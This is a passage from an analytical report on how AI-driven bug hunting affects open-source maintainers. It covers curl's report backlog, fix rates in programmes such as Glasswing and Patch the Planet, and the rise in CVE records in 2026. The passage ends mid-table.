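A bug takes time to fix, whatever its label. Some findings came with a patch that was almost right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open. Users had not run into most of these problems, and Stenberg said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, mentions another 25 findings from the scanner, all low severity, which the team put off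 until after its next release.

### Sharing the work in public

Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, wrote that he set aside a Saturday to catch up on reports but received about ten new ones a day that weekend and in the days that followed. In response, the curl team has required finders since 26 October to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public tracker. Only more serious ones stay private.

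In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) called handling minor vulnerabilities in public part of a "survival strategy". Each report takes the same amount of work, but more people can help by questioning the severity, checking the fix or looking for a similar mistake nearby. Stenberg accepted the drawback that attackers can also read about these vulnerabilities before users have a fix. He had considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but someone else could then have issued the CVE number on appeal.

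Volunteers seem to be helping. By 21 November curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, thought the public reports had given newcomers a place to start. Many of these newcomers also use AI. Their contributions need review, so he now spends more time reading other people's code. The project limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time because some submitted changes they did not seem to understand.

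### Is curl typical?

Stenberg's account covers only curl, which was unusual at least during its worst year. HackerOne told him that the number of reports to comparable open-source programmes, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply.

The later flood of good reports seems to be more widespread. In April, Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects had noticed the same thing, and listed 27 that had, including Firefox, Django, the Linux kernel and, this time, Ruby. He called the poll unscientific. His followers who had the same complaint were the most likely to answer, while a maintainer who receives one report a year had little reason to respond.

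None of those 27 projects is mainly AI software. AI projects' security policies describe how maintainers should triage reports, but not how many reports arrive or how many are real. Some policies can reduce the work. PyTorch's, for example, rules out any report that depends on loading an untrusted model. When a report goes unanswered, like the one that llama.cpp's tracker closed, an outsider can't tell whether the maintainers had too much work or didn't find the report convincing.

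Curl's percentages probably don't carry over to AI projects. Finders have searched curl for decades, so the remaining vulnerabilities tend to be obscure. Many agent frameworks are less than a year old and are designed to run commands, so a larger share of reports about them could be real and serious. They may also lead to more disputes over responsibility, as happened with Ray. The imbalance between finders and maintainers does carry over. Anyone can point an AI tool at an agent framework as easily as at curl, and a new framework is less likely to have seven experienced people available to check the results.

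### The cost of checking

Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* gives estimates for open-source software in general from Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation. A popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and each report can take a maintainer two to eight hours. At that rate, 100 reports would take one person five to 20 working weeks. Robinson also said that many senders can no longer answer questions about their reports, which suggests that they don't understand the reports or that an AI agent sent them.

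Finding vulnerabilities has become cheap. In his October talk, Stenberg quoted the security company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having a security engineer review each finding for half an hour would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes. This ratio is only a rough guide, because Contrast sells security products and assumed the half-hour. The ratio would be much lower if the engineer could discard duplicates without reading them.

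Duplicates are a large part of the problem for the Linux kernel. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, complained in May 2026 that the kernel's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because people were using the same tools to find the same bugs. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* also quotes Shubham Shah, an experienced finder, on the delays that result. Shah no longer expects to send original research to some programmes he has helped for a decade, because they treat him like any unknown sender. If other experienced finders do the same, projects overwhelmed by poor reports will also lose some of their best ones.

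Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes a broader Linux Foundation survey on a related problem. The 234 open-source contributors and maintainers surveyed estimated that about a quarter of the code changes proposed to their projects were low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers there worried most about burnout.

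The survey asked about code changes. These may come from the same people and tools as vulnerability reports, but they need a different kind of checking. The phrase "low quality or AI-generated" combines two different things, since AI helped with nearly all of curl's good reports. The answers are also impressions. Six in ten developers said they checked AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before sending it, which is hard to reconcile with what maintainers say they receive. Perhaps the careless developers did not take part, or did not admit to skipping these checks.

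The answers about rules and habits are more reliable, because respondents can look up their rules and recall their habits. About a third of projects had a formal policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten banned them. Three in four maintainers used AI to help check submissions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic.

### What would make reports easier to handle

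The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes and other software for running large systems, published advice for finders and maintainers in April 2026. The advice describes four stages: scanning for vulnerabilities, triage, writing and releasing fixes, and getting users to install them. Faster scanning moves the backlog to triage, where many projects were stuck. Kubernetes, which has a more developed process, was starting to get stuck at fixes as well.

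Its main advice to maintainers is to publish a threat model, a document that explains whom the software trusts and which kinds of bugs do not count as vulnerabilities. For example, if a program already requires full control of a machine, its user's ability to do anything on that machine is not a vulnerability. Finders can give the document to their AI tools before searching for bugs. Maintainers can give it to a language model with a new report and ask which part of the threat model the alleged vulnerability would break.

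Threat models would suit AI software particularly well because so many of its disputes concern trust. InfraScope could have used a threat model for NVIDIA's IsaacSim to determine that a notebook is supposed to run its user's code. But a threat model would not have settled the argument over Ray, because both sides already knew what the developers intended.

CNCF asks finders for a proof of concept that attacks the real software. AI tools often copy part of a project's code into a test and attack the copy, which is easier but may hide that other code blocks the attack. A person should review the finding, the proof and any suggested fix before sending them, and should be ready to answer questions. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts around it add that the finder should write the first paragraph without AI and explain the problem in a few sentences, and that anyone who can't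 do this does not understand the problem well enough to report it. The curl disclosure policy likewise asks people not to paste in long AI-written explanations.

GitHub has turned some of this advice into requirements for reports about its own products. In May 2026 it began requiring a working proof of concept and evidence of a concrete effect on security, and warned that reports in categories it had already excluded could damage the sender's reputation on HackerOne. Such rules shift work back to the finder, but they stop fewer poor reports than they would have a few years ago because, by Stenberg's account, a proof of concept that once took real skill is now "just a prompt or two".

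HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, is more optimistic than the maintainers. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), she says that payments to finders rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 222%, apparently over two years in which the number of programmes covering AI products doubled. That would be about 60% more reports per programme. Many of those products belong to companies that pay for triage, and the reports may include model flaws, so the rise is weak evidence about open-source AI software. HackerOne also makes its money from bounty programmes, so it has good reason to present them as healthy.

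Sprague expects routine findings to earn less, because companies can find them with their own tools. In AI software, these would include unsafe deserialization and missing authentication, which finders have reported repeatedly. With huntr's programme gone and less money elsewhere for such reports, maintainers may have to look for these mistakes themselves. CNCF recommends that they start now with whatever commercial AI model they can get, because attackers are not waiting for a better one.

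## Results of large AI-driven discovery programmes

The 45 findings that curl received in November came from one of several large programmes that use AI to search open-source software, most of which is not AI software, for vulnerabilities. The organisers publish large totals, but some count every possible vulnerability a model flags and others count only reports that a person has checked. Comparing the programmes fairly requires knowing how many of each one's findings were real, how many reached maintainers and how many the maintainers fixed.

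### Big Sleep: few reports, nearly all fixed

Google's AI agent Big Sleep has the best record. By October 2026, Google's public tracker listed 87 reports, and maintainers had fixed 82 of them (94%), according to Lbath and colleagues. At least those 82 must have described something worth fixing. However, Google runs both the agent and the tracker, and the tracker counts only the reports Google chose to send, so it doesn't show how many false leads Google discarded first. It also has no separate figure for AI software.

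### Project Glasswing: from candidates to fixes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can find vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes the results on a dashboard. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can measure only this open-source part, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without announcing the fixes.

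On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without one | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

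A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model found, before anyone checked it. Anthropic sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed about 12% of what it reported.

The projects Anthropic has named so far include the Linux kernel, Wireshark, LibreOffice and the encryption library wolfSSL, but no obvious AI software. Anthropic withholds a project's name until the disclosure period ends, so the unnamed projects may include AI software.

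### How many of the findings are real?

Anthropic had six outside firms reproduce findings and judge whether they were real. Lbath and colleagues cite a May 2026 count in which the firms had confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings from Mythos Preview. By November the figure was 94.2% of 6,376 findings from all Claude models. Anthropic chose the firms, so they are not fully independent, but other systems have done about as well. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent.

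The 94.2% figure applies only to the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe, and the accuracy of the remaining candidates could be higher or lower.

The definition is also generous, because the rate includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs the maintainer will not fix, for instance because they lie outside the project's threat model (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The rate therefore measures how often the firms thought a problem existed, which can differ widely from how often a maintainer learned of a new vulnerability. In curl's November batch, which no firm had reviewed, most of the findings were real bugs but few were vulnerabilities. In May, curl had received five Mythos findings described as "confirmed", but after hours of checking only one low-severity vulnerability remained. Results vary greatly between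 projects, and Lbath and colleagues report a confirmed share of 97% at wolfSSL.

Maintainers also tend to rate findings as less severe than Claude does. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings assessed by both as high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The outside firms' ratings were closer to Claude's. In the 1,868 cases on Anthropic's dashboard that allow a comparison, Claude rated 77% high or critical and the firms 76%. Anthropic says that the firms take a project's own severity rules into account, but these figures suggest that the firms often judge severity differently from the maintainers.

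### Did maintainers fix 217 findings or 629?

VulnCheck judges Glasswing much more harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeats that number and says another 4,866 findings were reported to maintainers. Lbath and colleagues, of the US standards agency NIST and two universities, count 464 fixes among 1,871 findings that a firm had reviewed and 165 among 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly.

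| | VulnCheck | Lbath and colleagues | Anthropic's dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, including fixed | 5,083 | 5,087 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 217 | 629 | 629 |

Different definitions can explain the gap between the three counts, which all use the data of 2 November. Besides the dashboard totals, Anthropic publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck counted the 217 ledger entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen compared the ledger with the dashboard and found that these 217 are among the 629 findings for which maintainers have produced a fix.

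The other 412 probably lack the label because Anthropic is still keeping their details secret. A ledger entry names the project only after the disclosure period ends, and Garrity could count the projects behind the 202 entries marked "fixed" in September. The label therefore seems to mean that a finding is both fixed and public. Between VulnCheck's September and November reviews, the ledger's count rose by only 15, to 217, and VulnCheck presents those 15 as all the fixes made in two months. The dashboard's count of fixes rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. VulnCheck's own list of CVE records credited to Anthropic has 442 entries, which also suggests that 217 is too low.

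The small differences in the totals matter less. VulnCheck corrected for what it believed was an error in the ledger, which may explain the four missing reports. Lbath and colleagues count nine more findings as reviewed than the dashboard does, perhaps because a firm also looked at a few that Anthropic had sent directly.

The fix rate depends on which findings are counted in the denominator. VulnCheck divides 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates to get 0.6%, but maintainers did not know about most of those candidates. Poireault describes 5,276 ledger entries as validated, although Anthropic had sent more than 3,000 of them without an outside check.

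VulnCheck's claim about duplicates is better supported. Poireault reports that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them, but the November total was 3,225. Anthropic says it stopped counting many findings that duplicated its other findings, and some that it had withdrawn. Maintainers had apparently received more than a thousand reports that are no longer counted.

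Anthropic and VulnCheck both have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells the models that made the findings, and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of its reviews. Cornelißen, whose article corrected VulnCheck's reading, runs a smaller AI search programme and recommends its method in the same article. Lbath and colleagues count fixes from Anthropic's data, so the agreement between their count and the dashboard does not independently confirm that maintainers made 629 fixes.

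### Patch the Planet: vulnerabilities in vLLM and OpenClaw

Patch the Planet, which the security company Trail of Bits announced in June 2026, covers AI software more visibly. Its engineers use AI to find bugs and try to send maintainers a patch with each report. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists 64 public pull requests, of which maintainers had already merged 37. Some of the 64 added tests or features rather than security fixes.

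A later dashboard from Trail of Bits shows 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases. It lists 1,357 (67%) as confirmed, though it is unclear whether the maintainers or Trail of Bits confirmed them. Maintainers had merged 466 fixes. According to Lbath and colleagues, the totals had risen to 2,118 reports and 506 fixes by November.

More than 40 of the listed bugs are in vLLM. Many let a user overload the server with a small request. Some models cut an image into pieces before processing it, and vLLM let the request influence the number of pieces. A tiny image could therefore expand into a huge amount of data before the server checked its size. The dashboard lists variants of this vulnerability in vLLM's code for InternVL, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-OCR and several other models. A more serious bug, in which a forged message reaches pickle in one of vLLM's worker processes, resembles the vulnerability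 in LMCache.

The dashboard also lists more than a dozen bugs in the agent project OpenClaw, several of which concern permissions. In one, the step that generates a name for a session file could run tools the user was not allowed to use. In another, someone with limited voice-call credentials could start an agent with access to files and commands.

These lists show that AI-driven searches find plausible bugs in AI software, but they don't show how many of the vLLM and OpenClaw reports the maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities. A few projects account for much of the programme's total. Scapy, a tool for analysing network traffic, has well over 100 entries, many of which describe closely related ways a malformed message can stop it from recording traffic.

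### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot: 99 checked reports

In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried sending fewer reports, cutting thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Two of the six are AI software: AutoGPT, which runs AI agents, and FastMCP, which developers use to connect models to outside tools. The others are Caddy, Express, ImageMagick and Netty.

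商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a trial in which Microsoft's MAI Cyber model searched open-source code for vulnerabilities and GitHub's security team removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The manual checks took about two days per project.

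By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities (56%), but only 14 of the fixes were in a released version. Most users can install a fix only once it is in a release, so they could get fixes for only 14% of the reported vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether all 629 fixes counted by Anthropic have been released. Its dashboard describes them as fixes that maintainers have "created and released", but its glossary requires only that a patch has "landed".

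The pilot does not measure the model's accuracy. Thousands of findings never became reports. Some were duplicates, and the published totals do not show how many of the others were false. GitHub and Microsoft also had a product to promote, because Microsoft announced a new version of the model, MAI Cyber 2, at the same time.

### Do carefully selected reports get fixed more often?

Lbath and colleagues collected fix rates from several programmes and grouped them by how the finder reaches the people who own the code:

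| Route and programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Built into the owner's work** | | | |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| **Curated reports to outsiders** | | | |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| **Bulk reports to outsiders** | | | |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
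| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

OSS-Fuzz is Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, and Project Zero is a Google team of security researchers. Syzbot reports bugs that a fuzzer finds in the Linux kernel. The work in these three rows dates from before language models found many vulnerabilities, so low fix rates for bulk reports did not start with AI.

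Curated programmes had fix rates of 58% to 94%, compared with 5% to 26% for bulk programmes. Lbath and colleagues warn against concluding from this gap that maintainers would fix far more if finders sent fewer, better reports, because the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports.

The age of the reports alone could explain much of Anthropic's low rate. More than half of its 5,087 reports entered the ledger after VulnCheck's September review, which probably left many maintainers less than the usual 90 days to respond. Project Zero's count includes reports up to three years old. A finder who sends only 87 reports can also choose the clearest and most serious ones, which maintainers would probably fix first however they arrived.

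The categories are rough. Anthropic and Trail of Bits both count as "bulk" because of their volume, even though outside firms had reproduced the reviewed Anthropic findings and Trail of Bits supplies patches. XBOW, a company with an AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, sent its reports to bounty programmes, which have their own staff and rules.

The two Anthropic rows come closest to a fair comparison because the finder and the date are the same. Maintainers fixed 25% of the reviewed findings and 5% of those sent directly. But the firms tend to receive the most severe findings, and the direct reports are probably newer on average. To isolate the effect of the route, a programme would have to randomly assign similar confirmed findings to different routes and follow them all for the same length of time.

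### Do findings outrun repair?

Even with the higher count of fixes, Anthropic's figures suggest that AI finds problems faster than people can repair them. Between September and November, the number of candidates grew by almost 12,000 and the number of fixes by 208. Many candidates will turn out to be duplicates or unimportant, but someone has to check them. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". A Netty maintainer in the Microsoft pilot said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that repair depended on the maintainers' limited time.

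Delaying reports for review also creates risk. By September, Garrity had found 18 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's ledger that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If maintainers or others can find these bugs while a report waits for review, attackers may be able to as well.

SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* argues that a finding improves security only if maintainers accept it and merge and release a fix, and users install the new version. SRLabs, which sells code audits, cites a proposed change to OpenSC, a smart card library, that replaced a function partly because the function attracted automated reports. One observer took this as a sign that developers were trying to reduce the number of reports and did not necessarily think the change made the code safer.

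One response is to supply a patch with each report, and AI can now write many of these patches. Lbath and colleagues report that Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. However, a patch can pass the existing tests and still be incorrect. In OpenAI's Defense Factory, which produces patches for partner organisations, only 0.53% of the fixes were later reversed. That is encouraging, but an incomplete fix could stay in place because nobody notices that part of the vulnerability remains. People also write incomplete fixes. An older study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

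Maintainers seem willing to accept patches. The Patch the Planet dashboard showed 466 merged fixes and 213 still open, so maintainers had merged about 69% of these fixes, compared with the programme's overall fix rate of 24%. However, the bugs with patches may have been the easier ones, and a maintainer still has to review each patch. Trail of Bits does not write all the patches; the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote their own after receiving private reports (Trail of Bits, 2026).

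Others want to pay for more of the maintainers' time. The OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress-testing open source security. It's time to step up* reports that Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, received over 30 vulnerability reports in the month to mid-January 2026, up from three a year earlier. The foundation asks companies to fund people who can handle reports and releases. It calls the effect of such funding "immediate and measurable" but gives no measurement, and it would receive some of the money. All six projects in the Microsoft pilot had support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which provides money and expert advice. That support and the careful selection of reports may both have contributed to the 56% fix rate.

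Code owners can also run the search themselves. They know which bugs matter and can decide how many findings to handle at once. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans of its projects that produced few false positives and came with separately reviewed patches. Apache ranks the findings by how people use the software, and each project decides what to fix. Lbath and colleagues report that three vendors shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code. They rate this evidence as moderate because a count of fixes does not show how many vulnerabilities remain.

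Anthropic's OSS Scanner gives maintainers some of this control, since a project has to ask for the scans. But according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities, and brand new projects do not usually qualify. Those conditions would exclude many of the agent frameworks started in 2026.

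## Public vulnerability records: has the pace changed?

Each discovery programme counts only its own findings. The CVE list covers findings from everyone, whether or not they used AI, so it gives a better view of the overall pace. Lbath and colleagues analysed the list as it stood on 31 October 2026, when it held 304,028 records published since 2018. Their figures cover software in general, of which AI software is only a small part.

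### More than twice as many records

The organisations that issue CVE numbers published 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, 2.3 times as many. The monthly total nearly quadrupled from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October, and records increased in every class of vulnerability.

Other counts differ in detail but also show a rise. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the public counter CVE.ICU had reached 97,664 for the year by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The rise also exceeded forecasts. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) reports that at mid-year FIRST, an international association of security teams, expected roughly 66,000 records for 2026, 46% above its first forecast. By September CISA had counted more than 67,000, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

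A new CVE record does not always describe a bug that attackers can use. The Linux kernel's developers give a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might matter for security, because they often can't tell at the time whether an attacker could use the bug. Their policy, quoted in the forum discussion *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, describes the team as "overly cautious". Many of the findings that curl's maintainers classed as ordinary bugs would probably have received CVE numbers under the kernel's policy. An AI tool that is good at finding ordinary bugs can therefore raise the kernel's CVE count much faster than the risk to users grows.

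### Who issued the records

Two thirds of the increase came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. GitHub and VulnCheck issue many records for other people's software, while the other four mostly cover their own.

Vulnerability records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose by a factor of 2.8 in 2026. Between 2019 and 2025, they had never grown by more than a factor of 1.3 in a year. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, rose by a factor of 1.6, although they had been growing faster than the vendors' records since 2022. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most so far from using AI to find vulnerabilities.

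That may well be true, since an owner can search private code and fix what it finds without persuading anyone else. But vendors also issue records for vulnerabilities that outsiders report to them, so the 2.8-fold rise includes outsiders' discoveries.

### More severe vulnerabilities, and older ones

The share of records rated critical or high (a CVSS score of 7 or more) rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026. Lbath and colleagues still find a rise when they compare only the same issuers or the same types of vulnerability. The share was already rising before the surge. With the mix of issuers held constant at 2025 proportions, it was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, then jumped to 57%.

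Trend Micro describes an apparently opposite trend, with the share of vulnerabilities rated "critical" roughly halving as the total has grown. Because its figure covers only "critical" ratings, both trends are possible if the number of "high" ratings grew quickly enough. Scores are also judgements, and issuers or finders may have begun giving higher scores to similar vulnerabilities. A comparison within the same issuers would not reveal such a change.

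It is not clear that AI caused the change in severity. Records that name an AI system as the finder were about as likely to be rated critical or high as other records from the same issuers. However, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), by Google's researchers, reports that half of the vulnerabilities Google considered likely AI discoveries could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google rated 39% of the likely AI discoveries low risk and 58% medium, while it rated 69% of the others low and 28% medium.

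That leaves about 3% of each group with higher ratings, so the vulnerabilities AI found were more often medium-risk but no more often among the most dangerous. The researchers think the difference arises largely because research programmes tend to aim AI agents at infrastructure and sensitive permissions. Lbath and colleagues partly correct for this by comparing records from the same issuers, which may be why the difference disappears in their analysis.

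The age of the reported bugs has changed more clearly. Among the bugs Lbath and colleagues could date, finders reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. This holds for the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. Most of the increase follows the overall rise in records, but old bugs' share of the dated records also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points.

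Lbath and colleagues could date most of the kernel's bugs, but outside the kernel they could date the bugs in only 2 to 3% of records. The estimates also depend on correct version ranges, which public records do not always include. The measure is almost useless for AI software because few AI projects are ten years old.

Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI tools have swept through existing code. This assumes that the code contains few enough vulnerabilities for finders to exhaust them. The number of records was still rising in October, and there was no sign that old, severe bugs were running out in the software that Lbath and colleagues could date.

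### Many more finders, most of them new

The records from January to October 2026 credit 10,326 different finders (people, teams and tools), 2.6 times the 3,987 credited a year earlier. The number of records with a credit grew less, to 2.1 times the earlier figure. Finders who had never appeared in a record before received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025.

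Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that people without a track record can now find vulnerabilities. This fits the experience of curl, which now gets much of its work from volunteers with AI tools. However, only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and the count is based on names, so one person who uses two nicknames may count as two finders. A "first-time" finder may also be a professional whose earlier discoveries went uncredited. GitHub's large increase in records could add such people to the count without any change in who finds vulnerabilities.

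### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Only 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026, or 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter, have an AI system named as the finder, either in the credits or in a list from an AI company or security vendor. There were 268 in all of 2025, so these records account for about 4% of the overall increase.

VulnCheck's estimate of the AI-assisted share is far higher. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company counted more than 100,000 records by mid-November and believes researchers found most of the vulnerabilities with the help of AI. If VulnCheck is right, only about one in 20 records of AI-assisted discoveries names the tool.

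Such a large gap is believable. Markovic notes that CVE records have no standard field for AI, and Stenberg found that people who report bugs to curl rarely name their tools, even though he thinks they all use AI. The lower figure also counts records that credit an AI system with the discovery, while "with the help of AI" could include a researcher who found the bug alone and asked a chatbot to explain a function.

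The best evidence for a large AI share comes from vendors that search their own code. The Next Web reports that Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 in July 2025, and that Microsoft credited AI for the record 622 fixes in its July update. In May, Garrity found in *The First CVE Wave* that Chrome's records for the year so far had risen by 563%, Apache's by 170% and Mozilla's by 157%. GitHub's had risen by 476%, and GitHub told him that the increase was spread across many reporters and projects. A change in one organisation's record-keeping would not produce so many increases at once.

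Even so, Garrity cautioned at the time that AI could not explain every increase. Several other things changed too:

- **Cataloguing.** GitHub and VulnCheck expanded their operations and added records for old vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. These two are among the six issuers behind most of the increase.
- **More code.** There is more software to search every year, and some of it is getting serious attention from security researchers for the first time. This applies especially to AI software, where so many projects are new.
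- **Growth that was already under way.** Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* tested the 100 most prolific issuers and found a recent, statistically measurable acceleration in only 24. VulnCheck and another issuer, VulnDB, had been accelerating ever since they started publishing.

Empirical Security tested for acceleration, which is much harder to show than the increase that Lbath and colleagues found at about two thirds of the largest issuers. An issuer whose output grows by the same percentage every year will show an increase without any acceleration, so the two results may not conflict. VulnCheck is an unusual source because it interprets the surge, sells data about it and contributes many of the records.

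AI probably explains much of the rise in vendors' records, since Oracle shipped almost five times as many fixes, which the adding of old records cannot explain. AI's share of the rise at GitHub and VulnCheck is harder to determine. VulnCheck's claim that AI explains "most" of the total rise is plausible, but the public records are not enough to confirm it.

Lbath and colleagues recommend recording which tool found a vulnerability. To settle the dispute, records would also need to include what the tool did, such as whether it found the bug by itself or only confirmed a person's suspicion. Including the date when the bug was first reported would let researchers exclude old vulnerabilities that an issuer had only just catalogued. Finders would have to fill in these fields honestly, and some have reasons not to. A vendor may want to advertise its AI tool, while a freelance finder may fear that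 a maintainer will dismiss an AI-assisted report as slop.

Cloud companies often fix vulnerabilities in their own services without requesting a CVE number. Even perfect public records would therefore omit some discoveries, and AI may be finding more vulnerabilities than the records show.

### Has AI software followed the general rise?

Google's researchers counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026, according to Markovic, and more than 1,500 of them became public in 2026. The monthly average rose roughly fourfold, from fewer than 48 in 2025 to more than 187 in 2026. For all software, even the busiest month in Google's data, August 2026, had only about 2.7 times the monthly average for 2025, so disclosures seem to have grown faster in AI software than in software generally.

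Half of the 2026 vulnerabilities were in agent orchestration frameworks such as Flowise and Langflow, which connect models and tools into a workflow. Many agent projects started in 2025 and 2026, so part of the increase must come from new software. Inference and serving software, including vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM, had 212 vulnerabilities in 2026. Nearly a quarter of these came from interfaces without a login or from server-side request forgery, in which an attacker chooses where the server sends a request. Both problems were already common in the studies of advisories.

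The total depends heavily on what counts as AI software. Cynet, a security vendor, reports over 2,100 AI-related CVE records in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. Google's figures imply fewer than 576 for 2025, and Shifat and colleagues found 295 GitHub advisories in a search covering almost the same period. A growth rate is meaningful only within one of these definitions, and of the three sources, only Google gives figures for both years.

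It is unclear whether the established projects follow the rise. Neither Markovic's account of Google's data nor the study by Lbath and colleagues gives yearly counts for vLLM, PyTorch, llama.cpp, Ollama or LangChain. Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) tracks monthly records by issuer, but GitHub issues records for many projects, so GitHub's total cannot show changes in any single project.

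Counts for single projects need careful reading. If vLLM's maintainers publish advisories for many of the bugs from Patch the Planet, its count for 2026 will jump, as TensorFlow's did in 2021. PyTorch doesn't treat harm from untrusted models as a vulnerability, which will keep its count down however many people look for bugs in it.

### The time to fix has hardly changed

Lbath and colleagues checked whether vendors took longer to fix vulnerabilities after the large increase in reports. They used a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that passes vulnerabilities to vendors and gives them 120 days to release a fix. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter in the sample had the longest median so far, 148 days, but covered only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

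Google's Chrome team became slightly faster at fixing vulnerabilities reported by outsiders. The median time to fix them was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report named an AI system, the team fixed the vulnerability in 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have been clearer or more urgent than the rest, so the difference does not prove that AI makes vulnerabilities easier to fix.

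These figures are limited evidence about volunteer projects. The Zero Day Initiative deals largely with commercial vendors, and its deadline encourages them to finish fixes in about the same time every year. The median also leaves out unfixed vulnerabilities, which still include most of those that AI programmes reported to maintainers in bulk. A maintainer could therefore fall far behind without affecting the median.

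### Are attacks coming sooner?

The answer depends on when the clock starts and which attacks count. Three measures give quite different pictures:

| Source of the data | What it measures | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
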